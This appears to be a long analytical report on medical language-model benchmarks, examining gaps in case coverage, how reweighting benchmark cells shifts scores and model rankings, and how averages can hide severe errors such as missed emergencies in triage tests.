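Coverage of administration is less convincing, even at the level of subcategories. One of its four subcategories is scheduling resources and staff, which includes managing equipment and stock. The five administrative benchmarks cover referrals (to hospice care, to ear, nose and throat specialists, and to one particular clinic), billing codes, and questions about clinical documentation. None of their descriptions mentions staff schedules or supplies. The preprint lists its benchmarks only by broad category,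 so readers can't tell which one is supposed to cover scheduling.

The list of tasks is also limited because its developers started from the JAMA review, which covered only tasks that someone had already used to test a language model. A kind of work that nobody had tested would therefore be missing unless one of the reviewing clinicians noticed. The 23 tasks added after their review suggest that they did notice some gaps. However, 26 of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford. Nine were in internal medicine, one was a pediatrician, one was a psychiatrist, and none was in obstetrics, so the group was better placed to notice gaps in hospital medicine than in maternity care.

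MedHELM does much better on patient records, since 12 of the 13 new benchmarks built for it use electronic health records. It also adds administrative work, which the JAMA review had found neglected. But its taxonomy sorts work by task, not by the patient's condition, age or pregnancy. A hospital could learn from it how well a model writes discharge instructions, but not whether the model does so equally well for a new mother and a man with heart failure.

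### PhysicianBench and its 84 cells

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer tasks inside a copy of an electronic record system, where they look up results, order tests, prescribe drugs and write notes. The 100 tasks come from e-consults at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist. The patient data come from real records, which the researchers altered to protect privacy.

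The tasks fall into four types and 21 subspecialties. Thirteen tasks cover diagnosis and interpretation, 26 cover prescribing, 27 cover treatment planning, and 34 cover investigating a problem or assessing risk. Endocrinology and hematology have ten tasks each, psychiatry has five, dermatology has two, and oncology and rheumatology have one each. Liu and colleagues don't print the two lists as a grid, but crossing them would produce 84 cells with an average of 1.2 tasks each.

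At least 14 of those cells must be empty. For example, the single oncology task can fill only one of oncology's four cells, and the three nephrology tasks can fill only three. The real number is probably higher, since it would be 14 only if each subspecialty's tasks covered as many of the four types as possible. The researchers also divide the four types into 14 subtypes, such as starting a new therapy or following up an incidental finding. Using the subtypes instead would make 294 cells, at least 194 of them empty.

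The average over all hundred tasks is still meaningful, and creating that many took a great deal of work. Each task takes an average of 27 actions in the record system, and physicians had to review every one, usually at least twice. Results for smaller groups of tasks are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report results for eight groups of specialties, and GPT-5.5 led in every group except nephrology and urology, where it scored 29.2 percent and the best Claude models scored 33.3 percent. Those percentages correspond to seven and eight successes out of 24 attempts, a difference of one attempt.

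Such benchmarks nevertheless often advertise their breadth by the number of specialties they cover. Liu and colleagues compare PhysicianBench with six other benchmarks in a table that lists 21 specialties for PhysicianBench, 27 for HealthBench Professional and nine for AgentClinic. In these counts, one oncology task adds as much as ten in endocrinology. PhysicianBench's list omits pediatrics and obstetrics, although it includes gynecology, with four tasks. Its e-consult source also leaves out most emergencies, because a doctor with a patient in immediate danger would not usually wait for a written reply.

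### A benchmark with almost every label

The Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) has much wider nominal coverage. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 clinical departments, with answers scored against 30 criteria. It also reports results for 11 patient groups, including newborns, pregnant women, older people and people with chronic kidney disease.

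Several of CSEDB's criteria address gaps that Rajkomar and colleagues identified. These criteria cover failure to assess the risk of suicide or self-harm, dangerous medicines for children, preventive care, chronic disease and the interpretation of test reports. CSEDB therefore shows that developers can write cases for these situations if they plan for them from the start. CSEDB wasn't part of the audit, which looked only at consumer queries.

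Each combination of labels has few questions. Departments have about 80 questions each on average, but 26 departments and 30 criteria make 780 combinations. If each question tests one criterion, that leaves an average of 2.7 questions per combination. Adding the 11 patient groups would make 8,580 combinations, about four times the number of questions, though many of these, such as children's medicines for older patients, make no clinical sense. The questions also cover about 1,100 diseases, an average of fewer than two questions per disease.

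CSEDB widens the range of clinical subjects, but its questions are synthetic, so it does little about the shortage of real patient records. 32 specialist physicians did revise the questions. Wang and colleagues include staff of Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, the highest-scoring model in their tests. This is a reason for outsiders to check the choice of questions as well as the scores.

### Which gaps recur?

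The next table shows how the two audits and the two newer benchmarks represent six situations. Units differ between columns, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Situation | Queries in the audit by Rajkomar and colleagues | Studies in the review by Matsuoka and colleagues | Tasks in PhysicianBench | Labels in CSEDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,190 | 11 in pediatrics | no pediatrics category | a department, four age groups and a criterion |
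| Pregnancy | 193 mention it | 12 in obstetrics and gynecology | 4 in gynecology, none in obstetrics | a department and a patient group |
| Mental health | 1,798 mention a condition | 7 in psychiatry | 5 in psychiatry | a department and a suicide-risk criterion |
| Older adults | 861 | no category | 3 in geriatric medicine | a patient group |
| Prevention | 513 | no category | no category | a criterion |
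| General practice | no category | 3 | up to 19 | no department |

Pregnancy and childhood are sparsely covered in every column except the last. MedPI also has only six patients who came about a pregnancy and none under 21. A general score is a poor guide in these situations because the right dose for a child or the right drug in pregnancy can differ from the standard answer. Real patient records are similarly scarce, both in the JAMA review and the audit of consumer queries and in MedPI and CSEDB. MedHELM and PhysicianBench are exceptions, and both drew on records from Stanford.

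How well benchmarks cover mental health depends on how finely the subject is divided. The broad subject is well represented in the consumer queries, almost one in ten of which mention a mental health or behavioral condition, and in MedPI, where depression and anxiety account for nearly a third of the patients. Psychiatry appears neglected in the review of studies, but the strongest evidence of a gap concerns conversations with someone in crisis, which an auditor with only a "mental health" category would miss.

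General practice is the best example of how labels can create an apparent gap. This most common kind of medical care accounts for three of the 247 studies in the review, but a study of high blood pressure or diabetes could count as internal medicine even if most such patients see a family doctor. PhysicianBench has 19 tasks in its family medicine, primary care and internal medicine categories combined, but all the tasks in the benchmark began with a question from primary care. CSEDB has no general practice department, but its questions include common diseases that a general practitioner would treat.

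The findings on age and prevention don't generalize across benchmarks either. Older adults are scarce in the consumer queries but make up almost half of MedPI's patients. Screening accounts for 22 percent of MedPI's patients, close to prevention's share of office visits. A developer who read only the consumer audit might add older patients and screening cases to a benchmark that already has plenty of both.

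Most of these figures describe one label at a time, which hides empty cells. MedPI, for example, has pregnancy cases and medication cases but none that combine the two, and counting each separately would not reveal this. Rajkomar and colleagues could count questions about medicines in pregnancy only because their taxonomy has a specific label for them. It has no label for medicines in older people with kidney disease, so finding those questions would require combining fields in the tagged data.

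## How much do scores and rankings change when the cases are weighted differently?

Changing the mix of cases in a benchmark typically moves a model's average by a few points. That is enough to reorder models with close scores, but rarely those ten points apart. How far a score moves depends on how unevenly the model performs across the cells, which the average alone does not show.

### The arithmetic of reweighting

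A headline score is a weighted sum of cell scores. Suppose someone replaces the weights w with another set, v, while the model's answers stay the same. The score changes by

S(v) − S(w) = (v₁ − w₁)s₁ + (v₂ − w₂)s₂ + … + (vₖ − wₖ)sₖ.

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the differences in brackets add up to zero. If the model has the same score in every cell, changing the weights therefore doesn't change its average. If its scores vary, the average can change by at most the share of weight that moves multiplied by the gap between its highest and lowest cell scores. For example, moving 10 percent of the weight from a cell scoring 90 to one scoring 50 lowers the average by 4 points.

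Rankings follow from the same sum. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, writes the lead of one model over another as

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ,

where d is the first model's lead in a cell, which is negative if it trails there. If the first model leads in every filled cell, then it leads under any weighting of those cells, because an average of positive numbers is positive. If each model leads somewhere, some weightings favor one and some favor the other.

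### Invented scores on MedPI's real case counts

Fajardo and colleagues don't report MedPI scores by cell, so this example combines their patient counts with invented scores. A model scores 80 in every filled cell except the two diagnosis cells, where it scores 40.

| What counts equally | Weight on diagnosis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient | 6.6% | 77.4 |
| Every filled cell | 5.9% | 77.6 |
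| Every encounter reason | 4.4% | 78.2 |
| Every encounter objective | 20% | 72.0 |

The first two scores are almost identical because most of MedPI's filled cells have 12 patients, so counting patients and counting cells produce nearly the same weights. Both averages leave out the seven empty diagnosis cells, and with either one, a model that does half as well at diagnosis as at everything else loses less than three points. The agreement between the two scores therefore doesn't show that the benchmark is well balanced.

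A second model that scored 76 in every filled cell would trail the first under three of the weightings and lead by 4 points when objectives count equally. The two would tie if diagnosis had exactly 10 percent of the weight. Whether the first model is better therefore depends on whether diagnosis should have more or less than 10 percent of the weight, which can't be determined from the models' answers.

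Empty cells distort the row averages here too. The first model averages 72 for anxiety and 80 for asthma because only the anxiety row includes diagnosis. Its averages are equal on the four objectives that both rows include.

Column averages have the same problem. Suppose a third model scores 90 with anxious or depressed patients and 70 with everyone else, whatever the patient wants from the visit. Its average is 90 for diagnosis and about 75 or 76 for each of the other objectives. The diagnosis average is higher only because that column contains no patients with the seven conditions the model handles less well.

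### How much difficulty varies between clinical scenarios

Real benchmarks also have easy and hard cells. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe PhysAssistBench, which they built from American hospital records to test models as assistants to a doctor. The model searches a patient's record, questions a simulated patient and enters orders. Each of the 324 sessions has four requests from the doctor, and another language model marks the responses against a checklist. This judge agreed with trained annotators on about 95 percent of the checklist items the researchers compared.

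The main grid is balanced, with 27 sessions for each combination of four clinical scenarios and three levels of detail in the record. The averages below cover 14 models in English and Chinese.

| Scenario | Average of 14 models | Best model in English |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the response to treatment | 68.1% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 75.1% |
| Medication safety | 67.1% | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 75.1% |
| Diagnostic workup | 61.9% | Seed-1.8, 67.8% |
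| Discharge planning | 57.3% | Kimi-K2.6, 61.8% |

With equal numbers of sessions, the average over the four scenarios is 63.6 percent. If discharge planning made up half of the sessions and the other scenarios shared the rest equally, the average would be 61.5 percent. If treatment response made up half instead, it would be 65.1 percent. Switching from the discharge-heavy mix to the treatment-heavy one would therefore raise the average by 3.6 points, even if the models performed no better in any scenario.

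The ranking changes as well. GLM-5 has the highest overall score in English, 69.4 percent, but does not lead in any of the four scenarios. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B comes first in medication safety and ninth in diagnostic workup. Some of the leads are tiny. The top three models in diagnostic workup are within 0.2 points, for example, so the leaders in the last column could easily change with another set of sessions.

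The level of detail in the record matters much less. Average scores for the three levels range only from 62.9 to 64.5 percent, so an uneven mix of levels would barely change the overall average, even if every case came from one level.

A benchmark that is balanced on two axes can still be unbalanced on a third. About a quarter of the requests in PhysAssistBench require the model to question the patient, and models score 26.4 points lower on these than on requests that involve only the record. If half of the requests did, the average would fall by about 6.6 points, slightly more than if every session concerned discharge planning.

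Some of these differences in score may not reflect differences in ability. Du and colleagues suggest that discharge planning is hard because it involves the patient's history and preferences and coordination between several kinds of care. However, each request has its own checklist, and the discharge checklists could be stricter. Both explanations would affect the average in the same way, but only the first would be a reason to worry more about discharge planning.

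### InclusionMed's index

*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) deals with weighting at a larger scale. The collaboration wanted one index for medical AI that would reflect the needs of different people, so it set up a matrix with three roles (patients and the public, healthcare professionals, and healthcare administrators) and three capabilities (knowledge, reasoning and agency, which means carrying out actions or producing finished work). Each benchmark goes into the cell that describes most of its tasks.

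They collected 388 candidate benchmarks, published between May 2023 and September 2026, and screened them on six criteria, including relevance to healthcare, trustworthy answers and novelty. Eight benchmarks remained, and they ran the same eight models on all of them. They then removed three medical knowledge benchmarks because at least three models scored 85 or more on each. They also removed HealthBench because the models' scores were too similar, with a standard deviation of 4 points or less.

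That left four public benchmarks. The researchers added their own private benchmark, InclusionMed-DxFiles, which contains diagnostic cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The five benchmarks fill three of the nine cells.

| Benchmark | Role and capability | Cases | Weight in the index | Weight if every case counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Professionals, reasoning | 525 | 20% | 50.8% |
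| InclusionMed-DxFiles | Professionals, reasoning | 312 | 20% | 30.2% |
| PhysicianBench | Professionals, agency | 100 | 20% | 9.7% |
| ALE-CLI, health and medicine | Professionals, agency | 22 | 20% | 2.1% |
| CHI-Bench | Administrators, agency | 75 | 20% | 7.3% |

No benchmark in the index is mainly for patients and the public, and none is mainly about knowledge. The Collaboration shows these gaps in its matrix and states that better scores on the index would not establish that models had improved for patients.

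The screening rules are sensible for an index that ranks models, because a benchmark on which all models score alike has no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight. They are less suitable for measuring safety. Eight models with similar scores on HealthBench could share a weakness, and the index would no longer include the benchmark that might reveal it. Removing benchmarks with very high scores also lowers the average below that of the full shortlist.

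#### What equal weights imply

Giving each benchmark 20 percent of the index weights individual cases very unequally. One of the 22 ALE-CLI cases, which involve computing tasks in medical research, counts about 24 times as much as one of the 525 HealthBench Professional cases. Getting full marks instead of none on a single ALE-CLI case would raise a model's index score by 0.9 points. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 49.1 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both have 48.9. That gap is worth at most about a third of the marks on one ALE-CLI case, and each model attempted each of those cases only once.

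As in MedHELM, weighting benchmarks equally also gives broader categories unequal weights, with 80 percent of the index going to professionals and 20 percent to administrators. Counting every case equally would solve neither problem. It would give reasoning 81 percent of the weight, which would probably favor GPT-6 Astra, the leader in reasoning.

A third option is to weight the three filled cells equally, which raises the administrators' share from 20 percent to 33 percent. The table compares the two weightings for the top eight of the 22 models. The right-hand scores and the index scores of the last three models were recalculated from the rounded role scores in the paper.

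| Model | Index score | Rank | Score with filled cells equal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 1 | 45.1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 2 | 44.5 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 3 | 45.0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 4 | 40.3 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 5 | 39.5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.7 | 6 | 40.0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42.9 | 7 | 39.9 | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 42.8 | 8 | 39.1 | 8 |

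Every score falls by 3 to 5 points, because all the models do worse on the administrative tasks. The order changes much less. The same three models stay at the top, and the same eight make up the top eight. GPT-6.1 Sol drops from fifth to about seventh. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 are so close that rounding could have decided which comes fifth.

Sol leads Grok by 4.7 points for professionals and trails it by 10.7 for administrators. By the formula for two models, they would tie if administrators had about 31 percent of the weight. Sol falls behind Grok in the recalculation because administrators' weight rises from 20 percent in the published index to 33 percent. On this evidence, a buyer has no reason to prefer Grok for clinical staff alone or Sol for insurance authorizations.

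#### Ranks by role, capability and specialty

The rankings change more when a single role or capability has all the weight. Claude Opus 5.5 leads for professionals, GPT-6 Astra for reasoning and Claude Fable 5.1 for agency. GLM-5.3 is 14th for professionals and 4th for administrators, while GPT-6 Luna is 8th for reasoning and 20th for agency. The ranking for administrators is based on only one benchmark, with 75 cases from the United States, so GLM-5.3's fourth place might not hold in another country's health system.

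Results can differ as much between specialties within one benchmark as between whole benchmarks. On the internal medicine questions of HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 60.8 and Grok 4.7 scores 56.3. On the psychiatry questions, Fable scores 45.4 and Grok scores 62.1. For a service that handles only these two kinds of question, Grok would score higher overall once psychiatry made up more than about 21 percent of them. The psychiatry scores come from few cases, since all five benchmarks together have at most 64 psychiatry tasks.

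Neither weighting in the table puts much emphasis on safety. The researchers also sorted the HealthBench Professional questions by the expertise they require. In the "safety and ethics" category, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 21.0, the lowest of the top ten models, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 59.9. Yet DeepSeek ranks above Sol when the filled cells are weighted equally. A reader could reasonably prefer equal weights as fairer to administrators, but they also move DeepSeek up the ranking despite its weaker safety score.

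The InclusionMed Collaboration has not yet tested how sensitive the index is to its weights. In future work, it proposes varying the weights and removing one benchmark at a time to see which comparisons hold. The recalculation above covers only one alternative set of weights, but it suggests that the top three are fairly stable as a group, although their order can change.

### Experiments with thousands of questions

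Larger experiments on general benchmarks give a better idea of how common such changes are. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which every question is labeled by subject and required skill. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English questions and 21,500 Korean ones. They then built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: drawing at random, drawing by subject category, copying the subject mix of MixEval, and copying that of Chatbot Arena. The last two are popular general evaluations. They ran 100 simulations.

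On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points across the four mixes in English and by 4.95 points in Korean. The largest range for any model was 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. These ranges are similar to the differences from reweighting PhysAssistBench and InclusionMed, though the questions here have little to do with medicine.

A harder mix may lower every model's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, so the researchers compared the distribution of each model's rank between each pair of mixes. They found statistically significant differences in 53.3 percent of the English comparisons. With 100 simulated test sets, even a small shift in a model's typical rank can be statistically significant, so this percentage is a poor guide to how far the ranks moved.

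Their comparison of individual subjects is easier to interpret. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5 percent) reverse their order between science questions and questions about art and sports. Most pairs keep their order even under this extreme reweighting, which moves all the weight from one subject to another.

Readers most need help telling apart models with similar totals. BenchHub compared pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other. The median difference in overall accuracy was only 1.24 points in English, but the models in a typical pair differed by 4.70 points on the average subject. Each model was better at some subjects, and the differences mostly cancelled out in the total.

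*BenchScope* (2026) tested how often the top-ranked of 4,576 models changes when six general benchmarks are weighted differently. It drew 10,000 sets of random weights, with every possible mix equally likely. The leading model changed in 38 percent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. With weights that stayed closer to equal, the leader still changed in 19 percent. The model that leads under equal weights ranks only 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

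Removing a benchmark can have a similar effect. When the researchers dropped the one that overlapped most with the others, the overall ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.946, where 1 means an identical order), but the leader fell to fourth. They concluded that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the choice of weights. This matters for InclusionMed, because its screening gave zero weight to HealthBench and to everything in six of the nine cells.

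### Why some rankings hold

In a similar test, Hait found that changing the weights did not change the order of 15 models. He used their results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, with 100 different wordings of the prompt, and compared three weightings. The first counted every subject equally, the second counted every question equally, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects, which raised their share from 40 to 57.5 percent. The leading model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7, 79.6 and 77.6 percent under the three weightings.

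This result is consistent with the others. The leader beats the runner-up in all 57 subjects, by 0.3 to 31.6 points, so no weighting of the subjects could reverse their order. The runner-up is also about 10 points behind, whereas the top three models on InclusionMed's index are within 0.2 points of each other. Hait notes that his three weightings are deliberately similar, so the test shows little about what would happen in a clinic with a very different mix of patients.

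The number of models compared also affects how much rankings change. Fifteen models can have well-separated scores, but among 4,576, many near the top are likely to have almost the same total and different strengths. Most hospitals choose from a short list, so their situation is closer to Hait's than to *BenchScope*'s, unless the models on the list have similar scores.

Models with nearly equal scores can swap ranks even if the mix of topics stays the same. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) looked for questions that favor one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over another of similar ability. It then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark with the least favoritism. It chose this half separately within each group of questions of similar topic and difficulty, and weighted it so that every group kept its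 original share of the score.

The overall rankings changed little, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in all five benchmarks. Only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all pairs of models from different families changed order. But among pairs within one point of each other, 31 to 47 percent changed order in four of the benchmarks. Random halves with the same mix of topics and difficulty reversed only 11 to 25 percent of those pairs, so chance explains only part of the effect. In the fifth benchmark, the selected half and the random halves each reversed about a third of the close pairs.

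Fixing the share of every cell in a clinical benchmark is therefore not enough to ensure that a one-point lead holds when the cases change. Two sets of 12 asthma cases could fill the same cell and still favor different models. Zheng and Yang did not test medical benchmarks, but there is no obvious reason why asthma questions would be an exception.

The experiments suggest a rough test for anyone with cell scores. The first step is to check whether the preferred model leads in every cell that matters for the intended use. If it does, it stays ahead however those cells are weighted, unless the scores themselves are wrong. If it doesn't, the next step is to calculate the weight at which the two models would tie, which was 31 percent for Sol and Grok. The choice is easy if that weight is far from any plausible mix of patients, but if it is close, the average isn't a good reason to choose either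 model.

### Weighting for a particular use

A clinic can avoid the argument over neutral weights by using target weights that match its own patients. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, describe a standard way to do this with the individual cases. Each case gets the weight

r = (the cell's share of the target) ÷ (the cell's share of the benchmark).

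The score is then the weighted average of the case results, which equals the sum of each cell's score multiplied by its target share.

The first invented model scores 80 everywhere in MedPI except diagnosis, where it scores 40. A clinic expects 20 percent of its patients to want a diagnosis, compared with 6.6 percent in the benchmark. Dividing the clinic's share by the benchmark's gives each diagnosis patient a weight of about 3 and every other patient a weight of about 0.86. The model's score for the clinic is then 72.0. This happens to match its score with all objectives weighted equally, because diagnosis has 20 percent of the weight in both.

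Matching the test cases to an application can change which model a buyer would choose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares model rankings on a general mix of cases with rankings on test sets built for five applications, including an English legal chatbot and a Korean guide to traditional art. The five highest-ranked models were a different group in every application. For the legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places. For the art guide, the top two stayed the same and the third changed. The published rankings have no margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The legal test also required free-form answers, so its ranking changes may reflect the answer format as well as the subject.

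Target weights usually make an average somewhat less precise. In the MedPI example, each diagnosis patient counts more than three and a half times as much as any non-diagnosis patient. By a standard formula from survey research, the weighted average over the benchmark's 366 patients is about as precise as an unweighted average over 283.

PhysicianBench shows how reweighting can reverse a ranking on the basis of very few cases. The InclusionMed Collaboration sorted the benchmark's 100 cases by the kind of work involved. The published percentages imply that 92 cases were about planning or carrying out treatment and only seven were about assessment and diagnosis. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 41 percent of all the cases, and the older Kimi K3 passed 33 percent. If treatment and diagnosis each had half the weight, the older model would lead by 51 percent to 35. That reversal depends entirely on the seven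 diagnosis cases, of which Kimi K3 passed five and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed two, and seven cases are too few to justify a hospital choosing the older model.

The method also assumes that the benchmark's cases in each cell resemble the clinic's. Increasing the weight of MedPI's diagnosis patients to 20 percent would make anxiety and depression stand in for every condition the clinic has to diagnose, including the causes of chest pain or a rash.

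Reweighting cannot correct for empty cells. MedPI's share for medication in pregnancy is zero, so an antenatal clinic that used the formula for r would have to divide by zero. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every situation in the target also occur in the benchmark. An analyst could instead drop the cell and rescale the other weights to add up to 1. This gives the same total as assuming that the model does as well on medication in pregnancy as it does on average across the clinic's other requests.

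## Can a good average hide dangerous failures?

A model can fail every case in a small cell and lose only a point or two on its average. That may be acceptable for general quality, because an unclear answer about diet does little damage and a clear answer to someone else roughly makes up for it. But most of the harm in safety comes from a few severe errors, and many cases give a model little chance to make one. A patient with a mild sore throat will probably recover whatever a chatbot recommends, so a good answer to that patient does not make up for advice that endangers someone who is struggling to breathe.

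### A cell with 2 percent of the cases

Suppose 2 percent of a benchmark's cases are emergencies. Model A handles 90 percent of the routine cases correctly and fails every emergency. Model B handles 88 percent of each kind correctly. Model A ranks first because it averages 88.2 percent and Model B averages 88.0.

In 100,000 real consultations with the same mix, Model A would make 11,800 mistakes and Model B would make 12,000. But 2,000 of Model A's mistakes would be mishandled emergencies, compared with 240 of Model B's. Emergencies are only 2 percent of the mix, so failing them can't lower a model's average by more than 2 points. A cell-weighted average doesn't solve this in a large matrix either, since each of 50 filled cells would also have 2 percent of the weight.

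### How often advice could cause severe harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured severe errors directly in *First, do NOHARM*. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. Like PhysicianBench's tasks, the cases are based on Stanford e-consults.

For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the potential harm as severe. Language models then compare each response with the list to find harmful recommendations (errors of commission) and missing recommendations (errors of omission).

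In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an immunotherapy drug. Her blood pressure was unstable and she turned bluish from lack of oxygen. Her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested continuing with a slower infusion and preventive medication.

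Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent or well-known language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases had the potential for severe harm, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. That share may be too high, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the response only implied it. Many of the omissions also involved counseling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor.

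The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing, and found that it could cause severe harm in 37 percent of cases. In the other 63 percent, no omission could count as severe, so these cases mostly lower the overall rate of severe errors. If all severe errors were omissions, the worst system would have made a severe error in about two thirds of the cases where a severe omission was possible, and the best system in about 8 percent.

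NOHARM's full set of 1,100 tasks consists of 100 cases and ten versions of each, altered in ways that should not affect the advice. The altered versions test whether a model is consistent, but they add no new medical problems. The main results pool all ten specialties. A breakdown by specialty would have only ten medical problems in each, so one more failure could move a specialty's rate by 10 percentage points. The specialties don't include obstetrics, pediatrics or psychiatry.

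### The most accurate model was not the safest

*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) compares accuracy with two kinds of dangerous error. A model reads part of a hospital record and a medical statement, then decides whether the statement is true and whether the record supports it. For example, a statement that a certain drug treats acid reflux may be true, but the record may show that this patient takes a different one. The two questions create a matrix of four cells, and the researchers balanced the test set across them.

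They treat two mistakes as critical. Both involve accepting a statement as true and supported. In one, the statement is true but the record doesn't support it. In the other, the statement is false, although everything it mentions appears in the record. The table gives results for four of the 13 models in the main comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported statements accepted | False statements accepted |
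|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 65.4% | 20.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64.1% | 27.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 40.9% | 31.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B was the most accurate, but Mixtral had the lowest rate of both critical errors. The two smallest Llama models had the same accuracy, although one accepted false statements twice as often as the other. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy of 64.1 percent also hides the fact that it never correctly identified a true but unsupported statement, a category that made up a quarter of the test.

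Mixtral's lead on safety is less convincing than it looks. It had the worst score of all 13 models at recognizing statements that were true and supported, so its lead may simply reflect a tendency to reject statements. A useless model that rejected every statement would also avoid both critical errors.

The error rates may also come from very few statements. Eight of the 13 rates for accepting false statements are multiples of 1/19 (3/19 is 15.8 percent and 4/19 is 21.1 percent). The test set should contain about 900 false statements of this kind, so this pattern would be unlikely unless the researchers calculated the rates on a much smaller set. If they did, the difference between Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral could be about one statement. The zero for Llama-3.2-1B is stronger evidence that an average can hide a failure.

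### ChatGPT Health and the two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give consumers health advice, including how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 responses collected within days of the launch. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians decided which levels of urgency were correct for each of the 60 vignettes, accepting one level for half of them and two for the other half.

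Each vignette had 16 variants, one for each combination of four details. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some patients passed on a misleading comment, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious, and some mentioned an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. The prompt required a single-letter answer, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The results below are for the vignettes with one correct answer.

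| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor in 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| All levels | 30 | 480 | 66.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged (recommended too little urgency) in 33 of the 64 emergency responses. If it had handled every emergency correctly, its average would have risen only from 66.2 to 73.1 percent. Over all 960 responses, about 81 percent were acceptable, and the missed emergencies lowered that figure by 3.4 points. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Most of the errors in the table involved too much urgency, which can waste a doctor's time but is much less likely to kill anyone.

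The emergency row is itself an average over an uneven mix of cases. The study's supplementary tables show that 28 of the 33 misses involved one patient with an asthma attack, and the other five involved a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the researchers added four classic emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. Pooling all six emergencies would lower the miss rate from 52 to 17 percent. The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for emergencies in general, but the asthma result would be worrying even if the pooled rate were close to zero.

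A reviewer similarly noted in the peer reviews published with Ramaswamy's paper that the original emergencies covered only two conditions. The reviewer added that the 960 responses were not really 960 separate tests, since most of the variations had little effect. Of the four details, only misleading comments had a statistically significant effect, and only in vignettes with two acceptable answers. They raised the share of responses that changed level from 3.3 to 13.3 percent.

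Another reviewer objected that people in a real emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that some will consult one anyway, and that even rare failures can cause harm when a chatbot has many users. That is a good reason to give emergencies a larger share of the test than they have of real requests, but the average score then no longer estimates everyday performance.

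The same study found an even sharper contrast in a suicide scenario in which a 27-year-old man says he has thought about taking a lot of pills. When the prompt included only his symptoms and history, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk, the banner never appeared. The average banner rate across both versions would be 50 percent, which describes neither. Across seven suicide scenarios, 10 of the 14 vignettes never produced the banner.

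#### How much depended on the answer format?

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned forcing models to answer with a letter. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the demographic and other variations, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested both the original prompt and a rewrite that sounded more like a patient, asking for a letter in some runs and free text in others for each prompt. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

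| Wording and answer format | Acceptable answers, 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
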